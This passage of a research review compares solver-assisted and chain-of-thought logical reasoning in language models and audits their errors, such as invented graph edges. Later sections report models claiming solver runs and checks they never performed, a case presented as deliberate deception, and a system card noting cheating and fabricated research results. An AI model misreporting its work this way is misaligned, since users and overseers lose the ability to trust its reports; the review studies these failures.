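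One of the complicated cases, whether a Greyhound is a Boeing 707, requires an indirect proof. If it were, it would be a plane. All planes in this problem are empty, so it could not carry several passengers, as every airline can. Greyhound would therefore not be an airline, and under the premises there would then be no Greyhound planes, which is a contradiction. The answer is therefore "false". A prover that works by refutation routinely searches for such a contradiction, but none of GPT-4's ten traces began by supposing that a Greyhound is a Boeing 707. In one trace, GPT-4 found no information linking the two and answered "uncertain", overlooking a connection that runs through all five premises.

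### Do the two methods make different mistakes?

Olausson and colleagues concluded that the methods are complementary. At least one method failed on 74 FOLIO problems, but both failed on only 21. The researchers inspected those 21 and judged 16 ambiguous or incorrectly specified, which leaves five well-specified problems that neither method solved.

The numbers support a slightly weaker claim. GPT-4 got 50 of the 182 problems wrong with the prover and 45 wrong with a trace. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect about 12 shared failures (50 × 45 ÷ 182), but there were 21. Without the 16 defective problems, we would expect about six, and there were five. So on sound problems, failure with one method barely predicted failure with the other. The failures may be more related than this suggests, because the researchers looked for defects only among the shared failures, and some of the 53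 problems that only one method got wrong may also be defective.

The prover and GPT-4 seem to fail for different reasons. On the five sound problems, GPT-4's reasoning went wrong in a convoluted argument, whereas the prover failed because of the translation. In one translation, GPT-4 had created a symbol `NotLiveAtHome` and also used the negation of `LiveAtHome`, without connecting them. The prover's errors also rarely matched those of the other methods. Of the problems that the prover or a given alternative got wrong, both gave the same wrong answer on 14% to 22%, compared with 52% to 56% for any two methods that relied on GPT-4's own reasoning.

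Someone who knew which method to trust on each problem would have got 161 of the 182 problems right, or 88%. But the comparison covers one model on one dataset, and Olausson and colleagues did not know whether the result would hold for other tasks.

### Newer models on longer proofs

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models ...* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) repeated the comparison with four models from 2025. Each method had a single attempt, without voting or retries. If the solver could not read a translation, the program picked an answer at random. The table gives accuracy on ProofWriter problems of depth five and on LogicalDeduction puzzles, which involve putting objects in order.

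| Model | ProofWriter: trace | solver | LogicalDeduction: trace | solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96.9% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.6% |

All four models scored 100% on PrOntoQA with either method. On ProofWriter, the advantage from using a prover had shrunk from 26 points with GPT-4 to between zero and two points. GPT-5 scored even higher without a solver, 99.6%, when the prompt included worked examples.

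These benchmarks had become too easy to separate the methods, so Wang and colleagues generated harder problems with proofs of up to 17 steps.

| Proof steps | Trace | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The solver's deductions do not become less reliable as problems get longer, so its decline must have another cause. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the model's translation, because longer problems give the model more chances to define a predicate twice or put the wrong argument in a rule.

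Accuracy on the longest problems depended heavily on the correct answer. The trace was right 94% of the time when the answer was "uncertain", but only 43% of the time when it was "true" and 29% when it was "false". The solver scored 98%, 58% and 56% respectively. This implies that only about seven of the trace's 122 errors occurred on problems whose answer was "uncertain", where an invented premise would be most likely to cause a wrong answer. Most of the others probably came from failing to complete a proof that existed. GPT-4's traces had led to too many definite answers in 2023, but on these long problems both methods seem to have erred toward "uncertain".

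Irrelevant material had a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues added copies of some facts and rules with the people's names changed, and neither method got steadily worse as the number of copies grew. Adding rules and facts that formed separate lines of argument lowered the trace's accuracy from 83.0% to 77.0% and the solver's from 86.7% to 83.7%. An irrelevant rule may slow a prover down but cannot lead it to an invalid conclusion.

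The solver's advantage may be smaller on ordinary text. The problems began as formal logic, which a language model then translated into English, so they should be easy to translate back. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the measured advantage as an upper bound. They also discarded problems on which a language model and the solver disagreed, which could have removed some that models find hard.

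### How many of the errors were fabrications?

Wang and colleagues used four language models to classify 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers on the new problems. They labelled 76.3% as reasoning errors, 17.8% as hallucinations (facts or constraints absent from the premises) and 5.9% as empty or incoherent output. These figures do not fit their summary, where they call hallucination the characteristic failure of traces.

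Hallucinations fell from 53% of errors on proofs of one or two steps to 5% on the longest. But errors overall were much rarer on short proofs. If we multiply each share by the error rate at that length, hallucinations caused errors on about 2% to 4% of all problems at every length, without a clear trend. GPT-5 apparently fabricated about as often on long proofs as on short ones, but made many more errors of other kinds. We cannot tell how many of those were omissions, because the classification has no category for an overlooked premise.

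Two examples illustrate the fabrications. In one ProofWriter problem, Bob is smart and smart people are green, and the question is whether Bob is white. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly derived that Bob is green, but then assumed that a person in a logic problem has only one colour and answered "false" instead of "unknown". In a longer problem, GPT-5 wrote that the premises explicitly stated that Teresa creates a memorial garden, but the only premise about memorial gardens concerns Amir.

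### Good reasoners can be bad translators

Translating a problem for a solver is a separate skill from reasoning about it. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with a trace and 45.0% with a solver. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the problems in prose instead of translating them as instructed, and the solver could not read the prose. But the score of the open model Qwen3-32B rose from 90.2% to 95.0% with a solver.

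The type of problem matters as much as the model. He and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o on several types in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* On EntailmentBank, which requires combining science facts written in natural English, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with a trace and 27.4% when it wrote Prolog. On Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given clues about things such as pets and drinks, it scored 28.2% with a trace and 71.7% when it wrote Python for a constraint solver.

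He and Wang attribute the contrast to what each problem leaves unstated. Science facts depend on rules that readers supply without noticing, but a program has to state them. The clues in a Zebra puzzle are nearly complete, but solving it means trying many arrangements and abandoning those that fail, which models do badly in their traces. The size of the gap on EntailmentBank is less certain because GPT-4o had no worked example there. On the Zebra puzzles, one example raised its score with Python from 38.1% to 71.7%.

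Xu, Beckmann and colleagues found a similar split between artificial and natural problems. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o scored 94.7% with solvers and 43.5% with a trace. On FOLIO the scores were much closer, at 69.1% and 64.7%. GPT-4o scored 76.0% on FOLIO without a solver when the prompt also named the problem's type of logic.

### Searches that do not end

Some Zebra puzzles were also probably too large for the Prolog solver. A puzzle with H houses and F features (names, pets, drinks and so on) has (H!)^F possible arrangements. When GPT-4o wrote Prolog, it solved 65% to 100% of the puzzles at every size up to about 8 million arrangements, but none at any size of 191 million or more. With Python's constraint solver, it still solved 12.5% to 65% of those larger puzzles. GPT-4o's translations into Prolog would not suddenly start failing every time at a particular number of arrangements, so the Prolog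 searches probably ran out of time or memory.

Some searches would never finish on any computer. This could happen if someone extended the payroll policy with two rules that make "verified" and "cleared" equivalent, and listed them before R2, which counts people as verified if the company has confirmed their identity.

```
verified(X) :- cleared(X).
cleared(X) :- verified(X).
```

To determine whether Alice is verified, Prolog checks whether she is cleared. To determine that, it checks whether she is verified, and so on forever. The premises entail that she is verified, but Prolog never reaches R2, which would prove it. Prolog is sound, but its usual search strategy is incomplete, and the result here resembles an omission. A technique called tabling solves this particular problem by recording subgoals already in progress, which lets the program detect the loop. Wang and colleagues used it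 for ProofWriter.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of first-order premises and every conclusion, whether the premises entail the conclusion. A complete prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. Olausson and colleagues describe deduction as NP-hard, meaning roughly that every known method can take impractically long, which is true but understates the difficulty of full first-order logic. Restricted languages avoid this difficulty, and Wang and colleagues limited the rules in their generated problems partly for this reason.

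In practice people set a time limit, and a program that reports "uncertain" when time runs out treats an unfinished search as if it had shown that no proof exists. *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets a language model write and run Prolog programs. The tool avoids this confusion by reporting "failure", "timeout" and "depth exceeded" as separate outcomes. By default it stops after 30 seconds.

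### Two meanings of "not"

Mensfelt and colleagues tested this tool on 400 problems from PARARULE-Plus, a dataset that treats negation unusually. In a rule, "not dull" is true of anyone the problem does not directly state to be dull, even if other rules imply that they are. A negation in the question has the ordinary closed-world meaning. The prompts explained both conventions.

In one problem, people who are not dull are kind, and kind people are smart. The question is whether Charlie is smart. The dataset's convention counts Charlie as "not dull" because no premise states that he is dull, even though other rules imply it. He is therefore kind, and so smart. The reasoning model o4-mini overlooked an instruction about how to read the premises. It derived that Charlie is dull and answered "false", treating the rule as standard Prolog would.

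Mensfelt and colleagues checked how many errors fell on problems where Prolog's standard negation would give a different answer or never finish.

| Model | Errors in 400 problems | Standard negation gives a different answer | Standard negation never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 0 | 1 |
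| Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 21 of the 400 problems are of these two kinds, yet they account for all six errors by Claude and o4-mini. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it suggests that these models sometimes use a familiar meaning of "not" despite the instructions. GPT-4.1's errors need another explanation, since 92 of the 95 occurred on other problems. It answered in one word with no written reasoning, whereas Claude often wrote out reasoning even though the prompt asked for one word.

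The perfect scores with Prolog depended on the prompt as well as the solver. The prompt included instructions for the model to record each stated fact a second time under the label `initially` and to check negations in rules only against those records.

```
kind(X) :- \+ dull(X).               % standard Prolog
kind(X) :- \+ initially(dull, X).    % what the dataset means
```

A translator that used the more obvious upper line throughout would have got six problems wrong and left 15 running forever, for a total of 21 failures, compared with five for Claude without any solver. Every deduction would have been valid, but the translated rules would have had a different meaning from the original ones.

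Mensfelt and colleagues then collected 200 problems on which the two meanings differ or standard Prolog never finishes. Claude scored 95% with extended reasoning, and o4-mini scored 94%. With Prolog, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 99%. However, the correct answer to all 200 was "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. The errors show that the models could still be misled, but the high scores are weak evidence of correct reasoning.

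### Conclusions that people rightly reject

All these comparisons assume that the strict logical answer is the right one, which Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025) dispute in *RULEBREAKERS*. Suppose someone says that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and we then learn that she is not in Sweden. It follows that she is in Stockholm, by the rule that "P or Q" and "not Q" entail P. Most people who know where Stockholm is would reject this and conclude that one of the premises is wrong.

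Chan and colleagues generated 12,800 such problems and paired each with a version in which the logical conclusion is reasonable, for example by replacing Sweden with Germany. A model passed a pair if it accepted the reasonable conclusion and rejected the unreasonable one, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. Llama 3 8B did best of the seven models, passing 61%. GPT-4o accepted every reasonable conclusion, but it also accepted so many unreasonable ones that it passed fewer pairs than Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model that passed 21%. The standard for human behaviour comes from earlier psychological experiments, in which most participants rejected such conclusions when they recognised the conflict with the facts.

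Some of the prompts asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion. In classical logic they do, so Chan and colleagues marked logically correct answers as wrong, and these scores do not show that GPT-4o reasons badly from stated premises. But their objection is reasonable outside logic exercises, where an assistant that tells a worried relative that Anne must be in Stockholm would be reasoning validly without helping.

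Giving a prover the missing fact does not fix this. If we add the premise that anyone in Stockholm is in Sweden, then both possibilities put Anne in Sweden, which contradicts the premise that she is not there. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover can still derive that she is in Stockholm, and it can also derive that she is not. A program that tests both the conclusion and its negation, and warns the user when it can prove both, would come closer to what people do. A prover can be sound without giving this warning, because soundness does not guarantee that the premises are consistent.

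Whether using unstated knowledge is an error therefore depends on what the writer of the premises took for granted and what the reasoner was asked to do. Whoever wrote the "Walden" problem clearly assumed that Harry is a person, so a translator should add that fact. Nothing in the problem about Bob suggests that people have only one colour, and the prompt restricted Claude to explicit premises, so Claude's assumption that they do was a fabrication.

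## Invented edges in graph-colouring problems

Claude's assumption that Bob can have only one colour drew on common sense, but reasoning models also invent facts that no outside knowledge suggests, such as an extra entry in a list that the prompt gives in full. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models on graph colouring and found such inventions in all five whose reasoning they could check. The inventions probably caused most of the wrong answers for some of the models.

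### How one extra edge makes a colouring impossible

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of edges that each join two vertices. A k-colouring gives every vertex one of k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

Suppose a graph has four vertices in a square, with edges (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and (0,3). Two colours are enough, with red for 0 and 2 and green for 1 and 3. If a model adds the diagonal (0,2), then 0, 1 and 2 are all joined to one another and need three colours, so the model will conclude that no 2-colouring exists. Its reasoning is valid, but it depends on an edge that is not in the prompt.

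Larger graphs can be just as fragile. One of Heyman and Zylberberg's problems has eight vertices, numbered 0 to 7, and four colours. Its 21 edges join every pair of vertices except these seven:

```
(0,1) (0,2) (0,4) (1,6) (2,4) (3,6) (5,7)
```

One solution colours vertices 0, 2 and 4 red, 5 and 7 green, 3 and 6 blue, and 1 yellow. Among vertices 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, the only missing edge is (5,7). If a model invented that edge, all five vertices would be joined to one another and four colours would not be enough.

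### Eight vertices and four colours

Heyman and Zylberberg's main test had 500 problems of this size, with 50 random graphs for each number of edges from 14 to 23, out of a possible 28. Of the 500 graphs, 306 have a 4-colouring and 194 do not.

Each problem came in two wordings. The "Math" wording gave numbered vertices and a list of edges. The "Friends" wording listed friendships among people named alphabetically from Alice to Heather, who were going to a party and didn't want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends. The models had to give a colouring or write "Impossible". They answered every problem five times in each wording, for a total of 2,500 responses per wording. Of these, 1,530 were to problems with a solution.

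Heyman and Zylberberg tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta and DeepSeek-R1, all released between September 2024 and spring 2025. They ran o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at every reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering.

Error rates differed widely between models. On problems with a solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong more than 10% of the time with the Math wording and more than 20% with Friends. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors on Math, while on Friends o3-mini made two and Grok 3 Mini made five. Several other models also did worse on Friends, perhaps because their training included more problems in explicitly mathematical language. Grok 3 Mini at low effort, however, did better on Friends than on Math.

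A model can make three kinds of error on these problems. It can say that a colourable graph can't be coloured, give an invalid colouring for a colourable graph, or give a colouring for an uncolourable one. False claims of impossibility were the most common kind for every model and setting except Grok 3 Mini at high effort, which made too few errors for the comparison to mean much. Its five errors were two distinct responses, one given twice and the other three times, word for word. Heyman and Zylberberg count such repeats as separate trials, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

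### Would the answer be right if the edge existed?

To find invented edges, Heyman and Zylberberg wrote programs that search a response for claims that an edge exists and check them against the prompt. They then read the apparent inventions by hand to remove false alarms. The programs miss some phrasings, so the counts are approximate lower bounds.

An invented edge does not necessarily affect the answer. Many responses contained one but did not wrongly claim impossibility, because the graph was uncolourable anyway, the graph remained colourable with the extra edge, or the model corrected its mistake. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore added the invented edges to the real graph and checked whether it became uncolourable. If it did, the model's claim of impossibility would have been correct had those edges existed.

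The results ranged widely:

| Model | Wording | False "impossible" answers | Share of colourable trials | Would be right if the edges existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Math | 39 | 2.5% | 33 (85%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Friends | 16 | 1.0% | 15 (94%) |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | Math | 143 | 9.3% | 17 (12%) |

A response can pass this test by accident. In the eight-vertex example, seven edges are missing, and adding either (2,4) or (5,7) would make the graph uncolourable. A response that invented one of the seven at random would therefore pass 29% of the time. That figure varies between graphs and rises when a response invents several edges, but DeepSeek-R1's 85% is far enough above it that coincidence is unlikely to explain the result.

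Most of Grok 3 Mini's errors at low effort need a different explanation. A model can also reach a false "impossible" without inventing a premise, by trying some colourings, failing, and concluding that no valid one exists. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) audited responses to 329 combinatorial problems of 39 types, including graph colouring, and found newer models making this kind of error. Some models failed to find a solution that existed and answered that none did, while others claimed a solution and gave an invalid one. GPT-5.5 answered 66.9% of the problems correctly without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 42.6%. These scores do not measure how well the models colour graphs, because they cover all 39 types and the researchers kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

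### When the reasoning is hidden

DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini have visible reasoning traces. OpenAI and Google hide the traces of o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so for these models Heyman and Zylberberg had only the explanation given with the final answer. Gemini and o3-mini at high effort gave explanations detailed enough to check. The other OpenAI results provide no direct evidence about invented edges.

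An explanation written after the reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model may settle on "impossible" for some other reason and then invent an edge to justify it. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check finished colourings and point out any edge whose ends had the same colour. GPT-4 typically picked two vertices of the same colour that had no edge between them and claimed that an edge joined them. It invented edges in 256 of its 500 responses, including 72 of the responses to 100 colourings that the researchers had made correct. Over the whole set, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. GPT-4 had to name an edge to reject a colouring, so we cannot tell whether the invented edge led to the rejection or the other way round.

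This doubt applies to Gemini's 15 out of 16, and less to DeepSeek-R1's 33 out of 39, because DeepSeek-R1's invented edges appear in the trace before the answer. But even a full trace may not show how a model reached its answer, as Heyman and Zylberberg acknowledge. They therefore looked for a test that depends only on final answers, based on a pattern in the edges that models invent.

### The last vertices in the list

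The invented edges were spread unevenly over the pairs of vertices, even though the graphs were random and the missing edges were therefore spread roughly evenly. With the Math wording, models generally invented (6,7) most often, followed by (5,6) and, less often, (5,7). With the Friends wording, the most common invention was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people, followed by Fran and George and then Fran and Heather. In later problems with twelve vertices, the most common inventions were (10,11) and the friendship between Kathy and Larry.

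Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models represent numbers or orderings in a way that makes later items easier to confuse. They also suggest that models may not properly distinguish the prompt from their own unfinished trace, and propose marking the two differently inside the model. These experiments do not directly support either explanation.

The design also confounds an edge's position in the list with the numbering of its vertices. The prompts list edges in ascending order, so the edges of the highest-numbered vertices come at the end. A model that colours in numerical order also reaches vertices 6 and 7 last, when its trace is longest. Shuffling the list while keeping the vertex numbers would separate the two effects.

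### Problems designed to provoke the error

If models tend to invent the edge (6,7), they should do worse on graphs that this edge would make uncolourable. To test this, Heyman and Zylberberg made two new sets of colourable eight-vertex graphs, each with 100 graphs for every number of edges from 20 to 23. Every graph in the first set has at least one missing edge that would make it uncolourable if added. In the second set, called "adversarial", (6,7) is always such an edge. Each model answered each problem once per wording.

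For almost every model and wording, the error rate rose from the original colourable problems to the first new set, and again to the adversarial set. The pattern was less clear where errors were few.

The first rise could simply be due to the new graphs having more edges on average, which gives a model more to keep track of. The second rise is better evidence, since both new sets have the same numbers of edges, but it isn't conclusive. Adding the edge (6,7) makes a graph uncolourable exactly when every valid colouring gives 6 and 7 the same colour, so a model that has given them different colours must go back and change something. The adversarial problems might be harder for that reason, even for a model that invents no edges. Heyman and Zylberberg could have ruled this out by renumbering the same graphs so that the critical pair came first.

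The responses support their explanation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Grok 3 Mini at low effort, invented edges accounted for a small share of the false "impossible" answers on the original problems, a larger share on the first new set and the largest share on the adversarial set. Greater difficulty alone would not obviously explain this increase.

### Difficult searches do not explain the errors

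In a study published three months earlier, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) had blamed the difficulty of the search. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* tested o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and four models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same kinds of problem. To measure difficulty, Heyman and Zylberberg ran a deliberately simple program 10,000 times on each colourable graph and recorded how often it succeeded. The program colours one vertex at a time and never reconsiders a choice.

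On eight-vertex graphs where the program often failed, all four ordinary models were wrong more than 60% of the time. The reasoning models did much better, but their error rates rose steeply on the hardest graphs, where the program succeeded less than half the time. With the Math wording, o1-mini's error rate was about 16% on these graphs, up from about 4.5% on graphs where the program succeeded 50% to 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rose from about 3% to 10.5%. The models seemed to have learned to follow steps but not to explore alternatives.

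That comparison mixed graphs with different numbers of edges. Graphs with more edges are harder for the simple program and also produce more errors, so difficulty and errors could rise together without one causing the other. In the later study, Heyman and Zylberberg tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on 711 colourable graphs with 19 or 20 edges. Among graphs with the same number of edges, both models tended to make fewer errors on those that were harder for the simple program. Heyman and Zylberberg could not explain this reversal, but we would expect the opposite if difficulty in exploring alternatives caused most of the errors. The reversal also makes the harder-search explanation of the adversarial results less likely, at least for these two models.

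### More reasoning effort

Both models with adjustable effort made far fewer errors at higher settings. Grok 3 Mini gave 143 false "impossible" answers on the Math problems at low effort and none at high effort.

To get enough errors to study, Heyman and Zylberberg gave o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, 500 larger problems with twelve vertices, six colours and 47 to 56 edges. Half had a solution. Neither model was wrong on more than a few percent of the problems, and most of the errors were again false claims of impossibility. Grok 3 Mini invented edges considerably more often than it had on the eight-vertex problems. In three of the four combinations of model and wording, most of the false "impossible" answers would have been right if the invented edges had existed. The exception was Grok 3 Mini with the Math wording, where this was true of 9 out of 24.

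Extra effort nearly eliminated the errors at one size, but some came back at the next. We can't tell from the experiments whether high effort prevents a model from inventing edges or gives it time to detect the ones it has invented.

### Edges the models may have forgotten

Heyman and Zylberberg did not look for forgotten edges, because a program can find a false statement in a trace more easily than it can show that a model ignored a true one. They argue that forgetting edges was much less common than inventing them. A forgotten edge should lead a model to give an invalid colouring, or to give a colouring for an uncolourable graph, and both errors were rare on eight-vertex problems.

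This argument is reasonable but probably overstates the difference. A model that has found a colouring can check it against the list and may notice an edge it overlooked, but a model that answers "impossible" has no colouring to check. Models may therefore correct forgotten edges more often than invented ones, which would make forgotten edges look rarer in the final answers than they are in the reasoning.

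The smallest problems also had the opposite pattern of errors. The models were given all 63 four-vertex graphs with at least one edge and allowed two colours. They made 18 errors in 5,670 responses across all settings and wordings. Eight were invalid colourings of colourable graphs, ten were colourings of graphs that cannot be coloured with two colours, and none was a false "impossible". Overlooking an edge could produce either kind of invalid colouring, but so could a mistake in assigning colours.

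DeepSeek-R1 overlooks edges in much larger graphs. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked it to find a path between two vertices. A path always existed, but the model had to look at least 300 steps ahead to know which way to start. The researchers read 20 traces that ended in "no path" and 20 that ended in a wrong path, and counted how many contained each type of mistake. Some contained more than one type.

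| Mistake in the trace | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a necessary edge along the way | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Overlooks one of the edges at the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Invents an edge | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In one trace, the model looked for edges from vertex 220, found (220,723), and wrote that it was the only one. It had missed the other branch, and everything it did afterwards was consistent with that mistake.

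In path problems, a false "impossible" usually comes from omission, whereas in graph colouring it often comes from fabrication. An edge in a path problem is a step the solver may take, so losing one can make the goal unreachable, while an edge in a colouring problem is a restriction, so losing one can only make the problem easier. DeepSeek-R1 makes both errors, and the type of problem affects which one leads it to claim falsely that no solution exists.

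### What an exact algorithm does instead

A conventional program stores the edge list and checks a colouring by going through the list once, comparing the colours at the two ends of each edge. The checker that Stechly and colleagues used is a single loop of this kind, and it correctly judged all the colourings that GPT-4 misjudged.

Finding a colouring takes more work. With two colours, a program needs no trial and error, because the colour of one vertex determines the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. With three or more, it may have to try a colour, continue until some vertex has no colour left, and go back. If it tries every possibility without finding a colouring, it has proved that none exists. The program reports that a colouring is impossible only after completing its search of the graph it was given, so it cannot be wrong in the way the models' answers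 were unless it has a bug or someone enters the wrong edges.

The drawback of an exact program is the time it can take. Eight vertices and four colours allow only 4^8 = 65,536 assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly. Twelve vertices and six colours allow about 2.2 billion, and 100 vertices with four colours allow about 10^60. Good algorithms rule out most of these early, but graph colouring with three or more colours is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. On a hard enough graph, an exact program would run out of time, although its list of edges would still be correct.

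A model with access to a solver still has to describe the problem to it correctly. Pati and colleagues let models write and run Python code, including calls to general-purpose solvers, for up to eight rounds per problem. GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.9% to 80.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 42.6% to 77.5%.

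## Invented solver runs and intermediate results

A solver or program improves a model's answer only if it runs. A language model can also fabricate by falsely claiming that it searched every case, checked every condition or called a solver. Unlike an invented edge, which changes the problem, an invented check can leave the answer unsupported even when every premise is intact. In legal reasoning, for example, models report verdicts from solvers they never ran.

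### Satisfiability and its harder variants

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, looked for such inventions in answers to satisfiability problems. These problems ask whether some choice of true and false values makes a whole list of clauses true. A clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. This list concerns who works on a certain day (∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not"):

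```
1.  Alice ∨ Bob
2.  ¬Alice
3.  ¬Bob
4.  Bob ∨ Carol
```

The list is unsatisfiable because clauses 2 and 3 rule out both people in clause 1. Without clause 3, it would be satisfiable, with Bob working and Alice at home.

Three harder problems start from an unsatisfiable list:

- MaxSAT asks for values that make as many clauses true as possible. Here the maximum is three. If Alice and Carol work and Bob does not, only clause 2 is false.
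- A minimal correction set is a set of clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, with no clause removed needlessly. Clause 1, 2 or 3 alone would do.
- A minimal unsatisfiable set is a set of clauses that conflict, but that would stop conflicting if any one of them were absent. Here it is clauses 1, 2 and 3.

The last two require a lot of checking. To show that clauses 1, 2 and 3 form a minimal unsatisfiable set, a reasoner has to establish that the three conflict and that each of the three pairs is satisfiable. A model can skip all four checks and write that it has done them.

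### The SATQuest audit

The SATQuest formulas have 3 to 16 variables and four times as many clauses. The models had no tools, and a program checked their answers with PySAT, a library of satisfiability solvers. Overall accuracy was 56% for o3-mini, 42% for DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

For the audit, Zhao and colleagues chose 20 pairs of formulas, each with one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable member. They asked the three models to find a solution to the first and to solve the three harder problems for the second, which gave 80 problems per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the errors, and a response could have more than one label:

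- a logic error, meaning a concrete mistake in a mostly honest attempt
- a loop, meaning repetition without progress
- fabricated execution, meaning invented solver states or checks
- an invented shortcut, meaning a made-up rule that avoids the search

The table shows how many of each model's 20 responses contained a logic error or fabricated execution.

| Problem | o3-mini: logic error | fabricated | QwQ-32B: logic error | fabricated | DeepSeek-R1: logic error | fabricated |
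|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a solution | 1 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| MaxSAT | 9 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Minimal correction set | 1 | 15 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Minimal unsatisfiable set | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 14 |

Invented shortcuts were less common, though DeepSeek-R1 used them in 8 of its 20 answers about correction sets. Claude found no loops.

Zhao and colleagues also grouped the problems by how many decisions a conventional solver needed. A decision is a point where the solver has to guess a variable's value, so the count measures how much searching the problem takes.

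| Solver decisions | o3-mini | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 10.3% | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| 10–76 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| 76–903 | 69.2% | 100.0% | 88.5% |

These figures are the shares of all responses, including correct ones, that contain fabricated execution or an invented shortcut. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures shift from ordinary logic errors to fabrication as problems get harder, but the figures only partly support this. Because models make more errors on harder problems, the shares would rise even if the mix of errors stayed the same. QwQ-32B made no logic errors on the two hardest tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 made the most logic errors on minimal unsatisfiable sets, and o3-mini made as many logic errors as fabrications on MaxSAT.

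The label "fabricated execution" is also broad, since it covers any claim that a clause is true when it is false. A model can write the same false sentence whether it misread the clause or never looked at it. In one of the paper's case studies, DeepSeek-R1 misread a clause with three alternatives. It found that one was false and concluded that both of the others had to be true, although one would have been enough. In another, with 40 clauses, it finished by writing that "all other clauses seem to have been handled earlier", a claim that can be false simply because the model skipped a clause.

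The audit is small, with only 20 responses per cell, so o3-mini's 15 fabrications on correction sets give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. A human expert checked only a tenth of the labels, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the expert agreed with Claude. Because o3-mini's trace is hidden, a claimed check may also refer to work that the labeller could not see. The audit is good evidence that these models often reported checks that were wrong, but weaker evidence about how often they had not tried to do them.

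### Reports from other tasks

In one example, Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the output of a program and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They present its response as intentional deception, based on the reasoning it displayed. A model's intent does not affect whether its result is a fabrication, but it could affect what would stop the behaviour.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) includes tests in which models without any tools receive requests that need an external tool, so any tool result in their answers must be invented. According to the paper, training models to reason better makes such inventions more common.

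Fabricated runs seem to be rare in stronger models on textbook calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 problems, which they solved mostly by writing Python that the researchers then ran. The researchers confirmed ten responses that fabricated an execution outright, eight from ClimateGPT, a family of climate science models, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none from the leading models, but they searched only the responses, and only for certain wording. Fabrication may be more common in longer research tasks. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World.

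### Mazes with code that never runs

A model that cannot run a program might still benefit from writing one, because code forces it to spell out each step. Gasparro and Ciancarini tested this in *Operability as Structural Grounding* on mazes with locked doors, where the solver must collect each key before passing through its door. A state consists of the solver's cell and the keys it holds, so a 12 × 12 maze with three keys has up to 12² × 2³ = 1,152 states.

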